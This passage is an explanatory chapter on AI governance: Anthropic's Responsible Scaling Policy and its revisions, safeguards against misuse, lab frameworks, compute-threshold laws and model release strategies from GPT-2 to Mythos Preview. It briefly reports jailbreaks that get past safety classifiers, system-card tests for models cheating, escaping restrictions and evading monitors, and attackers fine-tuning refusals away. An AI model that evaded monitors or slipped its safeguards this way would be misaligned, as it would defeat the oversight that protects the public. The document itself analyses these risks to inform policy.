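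The European Union has made some documentation compulsory. Since August 2025 its AI Act has applied three main requirements to companies that release new general-purpose models:

- **Technical documentation:** The company must record how it built and tested the model, including the number of parameters, the training compute and the known or estimated energy consumption. It must give this to regulators on request.
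- **Information for other developers:** Businesses that build on the model must receive enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- **Summary of training data:** The company must publish a summary of the content it used, following an official template.

Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the rules took effect. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the first two requirements unless a model poses what the law calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

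The summary is much less detailed than a datasheet. For data scraped from the web, the template asks large companies to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each. A newspaper could learn from the list that a company had scraped its site, but a small forum or blog might not appear, so the summary would be of little use to someone checking whether a dataset included the communities that "Stochastic Parrots" described as underrepresented. A company can also write the summary after training, whereas Bender and colleagues wanted documentation to limit how much data developers collected.

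The energy requirement should give European regulators figures that outside researchers have had to estimate. The law doesn't require companies to publish them, so people living near a data center or researchers comparing two models may still have to rely on estimates.

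## Review by dangerous-capability thresholds inside the labs

Scaling labs have a different form of review, which existential-safety researchers helped design. A safety framework is a lab's published policy for managing catastrophic risk, and it bases decisions about a model on the model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI.

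### From a named danger to a release decision

The early frameworks consisted of if-then commitments: if a model can do something dangerous, then the company must have certain safeguards in place. Biological weapons are the best-developed case. With the threshold and decision-makers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Name a danger.** Someone with little training uses a model to make and spread a biological weapon.
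2. **Set a capability threshold.** The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that might cause catastrophic damage.
3. **Test the model.** Researchers quiz it on biology and compare what people can do with and without its help.
4. **Apply safeguards.** If the model has reached the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, the company blocks dangerous answers and protects the model's parameters from theft.
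5. **Decide on training and release.** The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

Unlike a conference's ethics reviewers, the people who run this procedure can stop a model before anyone outside the company uses it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

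Anthropic originally grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2, for 2023 models, and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it expected to know more by the time it needed them.

### Biological weapons and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model was over the threshold. In a trial described in the model's system card, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The company decided it could no longer rule out the danger.

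Later tests have not settled the matter. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But passing them was not strong evidence of high risk either, since a novice with the right instructions may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

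The ASL-3 plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 had four layers of protection against misuse:

- **Access controls** give vetted users, such as safety testers, looser restrictions than the public.
- **Real-time classifiers**, which are separate AI models, check each prompt and check the answer as the main model writes it.
- **Slower monitoring** uses a cheap model to scan conversations and a stronger one to examine anything suspicious.
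- **Rapid response** teams fix newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards.

The classifiers matter most. In a 2025 paper on an early version, Anthropic's researchers tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. Of these, 86% worked against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. ASL-3 also includes security measures, because a thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without the classifiers.

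These safeguards had a large gap. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic left the biological-weapons classifiers off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. A safeguard can work well in tests and still not cover everyone who uses the model, though the gap doesn't mean that any contractor asked about weapons. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, in a report its policy required, and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February.

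Anthropic has also tried to find weaknesses before attackers do. In October 2026 it announced that an automated system had met the company's goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for reporting them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

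### Revisions to the policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. Version 3.4 was still the newest on December 2, 2026, when Anthropic last updated its list.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | If-then commitments and ASLs |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | General case for safety replaces fixed tests; testing every six months instead of three |
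| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Implied promise to pause removed; Risk Reports and safety roadmap added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust can request outside review and must approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised |
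| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated research revised |

Many of the changes gave Anthropic more room for judgment, and some followed lapses it had admitted. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Omitting these techniques could make a dangerous model look harmless.

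The first policy required tests to raise an alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) short of danger. In a more revealing lapse, Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish this safety margin, and it concluded that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the requirement. The current policy still has "scaling" in its name, but it sets its reporting schedule by the calendar and by what models can do.

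Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 on May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced that it had met the standard. The company said the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a public jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft by an employee. That may be correct, but a company that can change a standard a week before it applies is not bound by it in the ordinary sense.

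### Why version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed the wording in Version 3.0.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on every developer. If it stopped and less careful companies continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to its original argument for building frontier models. The company gave three further reasons:

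- Its tests rarely proved that a model had crossed a threshold, so they did not persuade other companies or governments to act.
- American politics had turned toward competition and economic growth, and federal action on safety had been slow.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

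Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old rules gave the company a reason to deceive itself. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so employees were under pressure to conclude that it had not.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, but they describe several drawbacks of the change. The old wording discouraged Anthropic from releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because everyone would have known that it had broken its word. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would have lost the company money. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. Other companies had copied Anthropic's framework and might now weaken their own commitments too, without adding anything in return.

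They were less troubled by the change than some critics because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and its promise to do so had always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, though, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the promise was firm.

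They conclude that honesty about the constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. That is persuasive as a choice between the two texts, but it supports the critics' larger point that a voluntary promise to stop is weakest when the company would lose the most by stopping. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to act on it. If only rules that bind everyone can solve the problem, as the company argues, then its lobbying matters more than the wording of its policy. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation, and the bill it circulated in October 2026 did little to address that criticism.

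Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors can make strong arguments that their own are safe. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

### Risk Reports and outside review

The new policy relies on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger from its public models and some it uses only internally. The report must explain why the benefits justify the risk. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public sees a version with some passages removed.

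Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report gives evidence for each claim and separately lists ways the argument could be wrong, for instance if models recognize tests more often than the company believes. This format makes the reasoning easier to challenge than a simple statement that a model is safe. Claude also reviewed the assessment.

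Anthropic may argue that a model is acceptable partly because rivals' models already pose similar dangers. If every company used this marginal-risk argument, it could excuse almost anything. When the argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

The policy requires outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review, but according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report. He also finds it odd that the report does not include cyberattacks among its main threats.

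Anthropic has nevertheless invited reviews that the policy did not require. In February, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make.

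These reviews are more open than Google's internal review of "Stochastic Parrots" because the reviewer is named and publishes its disagreements. Anthropic can remove confidential information from them, but METR can tell readers when Anthropic has done so. However, the chief executive and the scaling officer still decide whether to release a model. A critical review can embarrass them, but nobody outside the company can stop a release.

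### The threshold for automated AI research

The most important threshold in late 2026 is for AI that speeds up AI research, because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition because it squares the yearly gain. If developers use three times as much compute in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years' gains into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since research also needs chips and time for experiments.

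Version 3.4 added that progress must actually accelerate. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, the threshold would not be crossed, even if progress would have been half as fast without them.

In November, several judgments about this threshold appeared within a week. On November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, as it wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR also estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps as much as 3 times.

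On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz thinks the card was wrong and accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers.

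The dispute supports both Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous and the critics' fear about what would happen when one was crossed. Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have called for security against state-backed thieves, which Anthropic did not expect to achieve quickly. The company would probably have had to pause or use its exception. Under version 3.4, it must publish its progress and pursue its roadmap goals, such as keeping and analyzing records of all critical development work.

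On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is voluntary, and the company can end it when it chooses.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier is rated "High", and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model that could open entirely new routes is rated "Critical" and requires safeguards during development too. An internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements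 if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, an exception like Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation, meaning a model's potential to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale in high-stakes situations. It also covers cyberattacks, automated research and models that might resist human control. Google, too, says its safeguards will do much less good if other developers don't adopt them.

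The frameworks differ in the dangers they list, but management makes the decision at all three companies. None of the frameworks sets a threshold for discrimination or energy use, which the companies handle through other policies, if at all.

### Compute thresholds and safety frameworks in law

Governments have turned parts of these voluntary policies into law, and they use training compute to decide which models the rules cover.

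| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and secure it against theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models at release | Similar to California's |
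| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |

The European law presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. A company can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The duties for these models are in addition to the documentation that the Act requires for general-purpose models. In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

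California's law gives a voluntary practice some legal force, since a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish their reasons. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known objection to compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cleaner data, better algorithms and training on a stronger model's outputs can make a small model outperform an older one that took far more compute. A model can also gain ability by spending more time on each answer, which a count of training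 operations leaves out. Hooker recommended combining thresholds that are updated as the field changes with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk and propose using it only as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders can check it against the number of chips, and a threshold spares small companies from rules meant for large ones. Regulators would then test a model's capabilities to decide which safeguards it needs.

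A filter has to catch the dangerous cases, though, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP no longer catches them reliably, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less compute. California's requirement to report on each new frontier model might therefore not apply to them, even if one larger model brings the company itself under the law. The European threshold works better as a filter because it is ten times lower and the Commission can make exceptions to it. Hooker was right about fixed numbers, but her objection is much weaker against a low threshold used only to decide who gets tested.

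The newest commitments concern outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. The companies will also choose their own auditors, which raises the same doubts about independence as Anthropic's draft bill.

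*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a closer form of scrutiny, in which evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to host such evaluators, and Amodei wants a law to require them, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. An inside evaluator could notice a problem like the missing classifiers without waiting for a report, but to prevent harm, they would also need a contact with the power to act.

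### What one system card covers

Most outsiders see the results of these reviews in system cards, the reports that labs publish on a model's tests and safeguards. A recent example is the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organizations can apply to use Mythos.

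The card gives the most detail on biology. In one exercise, experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the resulting plans without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but objects that the company never said what score would have changed its conclusion.

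His review follows the card's numbered sections and focuses on what is new. The table sets these against questions the two research communities would ask. The bias entry draws on the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, from September.

| Question | Answer in the card |
|---|---|
| Could it help someone cause a catastrophe? | Detailed: trials with biologists and a section on cyberattacks |
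| Could it act dangerously on its own? | Detailed: tests for cheating, escaping restrictions and evading monitors, plus a report by METR |
| Is it biased? | Brief: the September summary mentions bias tests |
| What did it learn from? | General: a training summary much like those in earlier cards |
| How much energy did it use? | No section in Mowshowitz's outline |
| Whom does it affect, and did anyone ask them? | No section in Mowshowitz's outline |

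An existential-safety researcher can use the card to dispute Anthropic's conclusions, as Mowshowitz does, but an ethics researcher has much less to work with. Earlier Anthropic cards described training data by broad type, such as public web pages and data from contractors, which is too general to show whose writing the company collected or filtered out. The bias results in those cards came from benchmarks such as BBQ, where a good score reveals little about prejudice against a dialect.

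The card does contain a long assessment of the model's own welfare, so Anthropic is willing to go well beyond catastrophic risk when a subject interests it. Length therefore can't be the reason the card leaves out electricity use and the views of people who live with the model's effects. Anthropic must already record energy consumption for European regulators, so publishing a figure would take little extra work.

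## Staged, hosted, open and withheld releases of models

A system card gives outsiders the developer's account of a model. How the developer releases the model affects what outsiders can find out for themselves and how easily they can misuse it.

### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges releases by how much of a system outsiders receive. Irene Solaiman worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face. The table lists her six levels with an example of each.

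| Level | What outsiders receive | What they can check | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (DeepMind's Gopher) | Nothing, or a few chosen examples | Almost nothing | Everything |
| Staged (GPT-2) | Smaller or more limited versions first | The versions released so far | When the next stage comes |
| Hosted in an app (Midjourney) | Answers to what they type | Visible behavior, mostly by hand | Who uses the model, and for what |
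| Hosted through a programming interface (GPT-3) | Answers to automated queries, and sometimes fine-tuning | Behavior across thousands of tests | Who uses the model, for what and how much |
| Downloadable (Meta's OPT-175B) | The trained parameters | The model's internal activity and the effects of retraining | Very little, since users can remove filters |
| Fully open (BLOOM) | Parameters, training data, code and documentation | Where the model's faults come from | Very little |

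Restrictions on access can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the parameters later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

Ranking releases on a single scale also hides the difference between releasing training data and releasing parameters, which matters to both communities. An ethics researcher needs the training data to find out whose writing a model learned from, because the parameters don't reveal it. Someone worried about cyberattacks cares more about the parameters, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most open-weight models come without their training data. They are nearly as useful to an attacker as fully open models, but they don't reduce documentation debt.

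### GPT-2 and release by parameter count

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, and published only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the company's reasons. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. Staff were unsure how serious these risks were, but they wanted to set an example because they thought labs should get used to releasing models cautiously before the models became really dangerous.

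Other groups were building similar models throughout the nine months of the release.

| 2019 | OpenAI's releases | Similar models |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million, with sample text from all four versions | A Seattle team publishes small versions of Grover, a model trained to write fake news |
| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announces a copy of the largest GPT-2 but decides not to publish it |
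| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University publish a copy with 1.5 billion parameters |
| September | | Salesforce publishes CTRL, with 1.6 billion; the Seattle team publishes the largest Grover |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no evidence that any of them had done so, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Most of these people knew little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted their interest. The monitoring couldn't show what criminal groups or intelligence agencies were doing in private. Several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models.

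OpenAI also gave four outside institutions access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed disinformation written by the model, and found that increases in model size brought diminishing gains in its ability to fool readers. The Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model, the University of Texas at Austin studied ways to detect its text, and the University of Oregon studied bias. Bias was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for holding the model back. Its February announcement warned that people could use large language models to produce biased language at scale.

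The delay was short because GPT-2 was fairly cheap to copy. Renting the computers cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and OpenAI had published much of the code. Google's cloud business gave Leahy and the Brown students free use of its chips because it wanted researchers to adopt them. One of the Brown students said Google asked them to publish their model quietly. A malicious user could have downloaded a model like the largest GPT-2 four to seven months after the announcement, depending on which copy counts as equivalent.

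Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI, had meant to publish his version. OpenAI's policy director told him how Russia had used disinformation, but this did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that a habit of caution would matter when AI systems became far more powerful. Leahy changed his mind at once. Hugging Face, Nvidia and the Israeli company AI21 also held back their larger models, though AI21 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of fake news.

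### Objections from language researchers

Many language researchers complained that GPT-2 used known methods with more data and computing power. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, accepted this in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* but argued that the results were still new. He compared models by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the best perplexity fell only from 18.3 to 17.48, and one critic mocked the idea that an improvement of 0.8 had made the model dangerous.

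The critics and OpenAI were partly talking about different things. An old method can produce new results in a larger model, and a spammer could use those results whether they came from the method or the model's size. But the critics' point was relevant to whether withholding the model would work. If other groups needed only text and computing power to reproduce it, they could get both. Zelikman himself expected a copy within months.

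Others called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI could hardly warn about a new danger without also claiming a scientific advance, and academics already resented how well companies marketed their papers. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, objected because he thought researchers needed the largest models to develop defenses. His team had used Grover to build a detector of machine-written news. When researchers emailed him, he looked up their names online and then sent them the largest version.

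*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) suggests that people who disagree about openness often disagree about facts, such as how much harm a model could do, whether another group would soon release the same thing, or how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive. Restricting release can leave a few wealthy groups in control of the technology, but a delay can help if people use the time to prepare defenses, as they do when a security researcher reports a software flaw privately before publishing it.

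The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-2 in stages. The model may have been harmless, or too hard to control to be useful to spammers. Releasing smaller versions first was also a crude way to limit harm, because a smaller version is worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks such as correcting grammar and writing poetry. OpenAI could not take back a version after publishing it.

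### GPT-3 and the compute barrier

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently, through a programming interface it announced in June 2020. Customers could send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and receive its output, but they did not get a copy of the model.

This worked because GPT-3 was so much bigger than GPT-2, with over 100 times as many parameters. Estimates of the increase in training compute range from about 125-fold to Anthropic's 250-fold. GPT-2 generally fitted on one graphics chip, while GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which took skilled engineers as well as money.

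GPT-3 was much harder to copy than GPT-2, which Leahy had reproduced alone. He wanted researchers to have an open GPT-3 so that they could learn how such models worked before more dangerous ones arrived. EleutherAI tried to build one, but Google's free computing was no longer enough. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, offered to buy chips and let the group train on them, but a worldwide shortage delayed delivery. By February 2022 EleutherAI had released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion. Full-size models that outsiders could download, OPT-175B and BLOOM, appeared that May and July, two years after GPT-3. An OpenAI employee had expected the barrier to copying GPT-3 to last a year at best.

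GPT-3's size also made hosted access more attractive to users, because running a copy would have required hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Users had less need for their own copy because they could give GPT-3 a new task by describing it in the prompt, while earlier models usually needed further training.

OpenAI could enforce rules for GPT-3 that it could not have enforced for GPT-2, as long as nobody else offered an equivalent model. Developers had to submit their products for approval. Banned uses included politics, posting to social media and medical diagnosis. By March 2021 GPT-3 was writing 4.5 billion words a day, so OpenAI relied mostly on programs to detect violations. It could cut off anyone who broke the rules. It could also forbid one use of the model and allow another, which is not possible by withholding the larger version.

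Two early cases show what monitoring could and couldn't do:

- **AI Dungeon:** In 2021 OpenAI found that some players of this text adventure game were using GPT-3 to write sexual stories about children. It asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".
- **A self-help blog:** A Berkeley student without access of his own got GPT-3 articles through a doctoral student and posted them online for two weeks as if a person had written them. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not step in, and the text itself gave little reason to, since the deception lay in where he posted it.

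Safety was only one of OpenAI's motives for offering GPT-3 through a hosted interface. Staff had built the interface around the start of 2020 so that colleagues could experiment with the model, and soon saw that they could sell it. A product would also please Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion the year before. But selling access worked against the research team's earlier effort to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3. Besides delaying its paper, the team had filled it with dull detail and published it without a company announcement. Public interest soared in July, after the first customers shared what the model could do.

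OpenAI could enforce its rules for GPT-3 because of the high cost of a model that large, the same cost that ethics researchers blame for concentrating power. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be relatively open, while large companies usually kept their more powerful models closed.

### BLOOM and open release with conditions

BLOOM was an attempt to build a model of GPT-3's size without that secrecy. BigScience, a group of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, released it in July 2022. It has 176 billion parameters and handles 46 human languages. The group trained it on a public supercomputer in France. Over 30 working groups took on tasks ranging from choosing data to measuring the carbon footprint.

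Its training data came to 1.6 terabytes, almost three times the size of GPT-3's. About 62% of the text came from sources that contributors had chosen and documented, and the rest from a filtered crawl of the web. This is much closer than usual practice to what "Stochastic Parrots" asked for, and it shows that documentation depends on how people collect a dataset as well as on its size. But the web crawl was still too large for anyone to read, and few groups could find hundreds of volunteers to describe the other sources.

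Anyone can download BLOOM, but its license forbids using it to give medical advice or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The license also requires users to say that a machine wrote any BLOOM text they publish, and to pass on the same restrictions if they share a modified version.

A license gives BigScience grounds for legal action against someone who breaks it, but no way to detect the violation or switch off the model. It may deter a hospital or a police department, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, but it won't deter an anonymous spammer. By contrast, OpenAI could stop a GPT-3 user within minutes, but its arrangement didn't let outsiders examine the data or the parameters.

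### Why ethics researchers disagree about openness

Much of the evidence for ethics researchers' claims about scale comes from open systems. Birhane and colleagues, for example, could audit LAION only because it was public. Openness also lets people adapt a model for a language or community that large companies neglect.

But an open image generator can harm people who gain nothing from being able to download or inspect it, such as someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic image. Publishing the training data can spread private information about people who never agreed to be in it, so a researcher may want companies to document a dataset fully without giving everyone a copy. Solaiman warns that a closed process concentrates power and that an open one that neglects ethics can spread bias and misuse. She also points out that a model published by a large company was still shaped by people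 working toward that company's interests.

Some ethics researchers think the release method matters less than the decision to build the system. A program that claims to detect criminals from their faces would do harm whether a company sold access to it or gave it away. Bender and Gebru extend this objection to general-purpose chatbots. If the objection is to the energy used in training or to text taken without consent, most of the harm has happened before anyone decides about release.

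Whittlestone and Ovadya also considered assessing research before it starts, as hospitals do for studies on patients, and dropping projects that look too dangerous. They acknowledged that this is difficult in AI, where researchers often develop abilities with many possible uses. Such an assessment is easier for the face-reading program than for a language model.

### Withheld research and outside audit

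Some existential-safety researchers withhold ideas as well as models. MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to publish them. Its staff feared that work on understanding AI could also help people build more capable systems. Earlier that year, OpenAI had said in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

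Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The company publishes a great deal of safety research, though it decides case by case what to publish.

The argument for secrecy is strongest when a result is easy to use and hard to discover. It is weaker when rivals are about to find the same thing, and outsiders can seldom tell which situation they are looking at. A lab also has a commercial reason to hide whatever makes its models better, so it gives up much less by withholding capabilities research than by withholding products.

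Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that its private research had made less progress than it had hoped. Other researchers could not check whether the approach was wrong or only unfinished, and they could not learn from it to avoid repeating it. In a scaling lab, private findings may also support decisions that affect everyone. Anthropic's judgment that its models have not crossed the threshold for automated research depends partly on internal records of how fast research is progressing. METR could challenge that judgment because Anthropic showed it some of this evidence, but most outside researchers have no such access.

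Confidential audits are a reasonable compromise where publication would be dangerous. They can't fully replace publication, because a few chosen auditors will tend to look for problems they already know about. Academics discovered the prejudice against dialects in language models because they were free to ask a question that the developers had not asked.

### Open weights near the frontier

The compute barrier has become less effective since GPT-3, because the best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading ones. A lab that restricts access to a model can expect a similar one to be available without restrictions soon afterward.

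In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. It could not rely on monitoring, because users would run the models on their own machines. So before release, it imitated an attacker by training the larger model, with 120 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This modified version stayed below the "High" threshold in the company's safety framework. Such training is a better test for an open model than checking whether it refuses harmful requests, since an attacker can train the refusals away. But attackers may later find better methods, and OpenAI can't recall the copies.

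Existential-safety researchers also have reasons to want open weights, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. The case for publishing a model is therefore good when the model is useful for research and too weak to cause a catastrophe. As open models improve, fewer of the best ones will clearly be that weak.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos could also write programs to exploit many of the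 flaws it found.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and fixing them was the slowest part of the work. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

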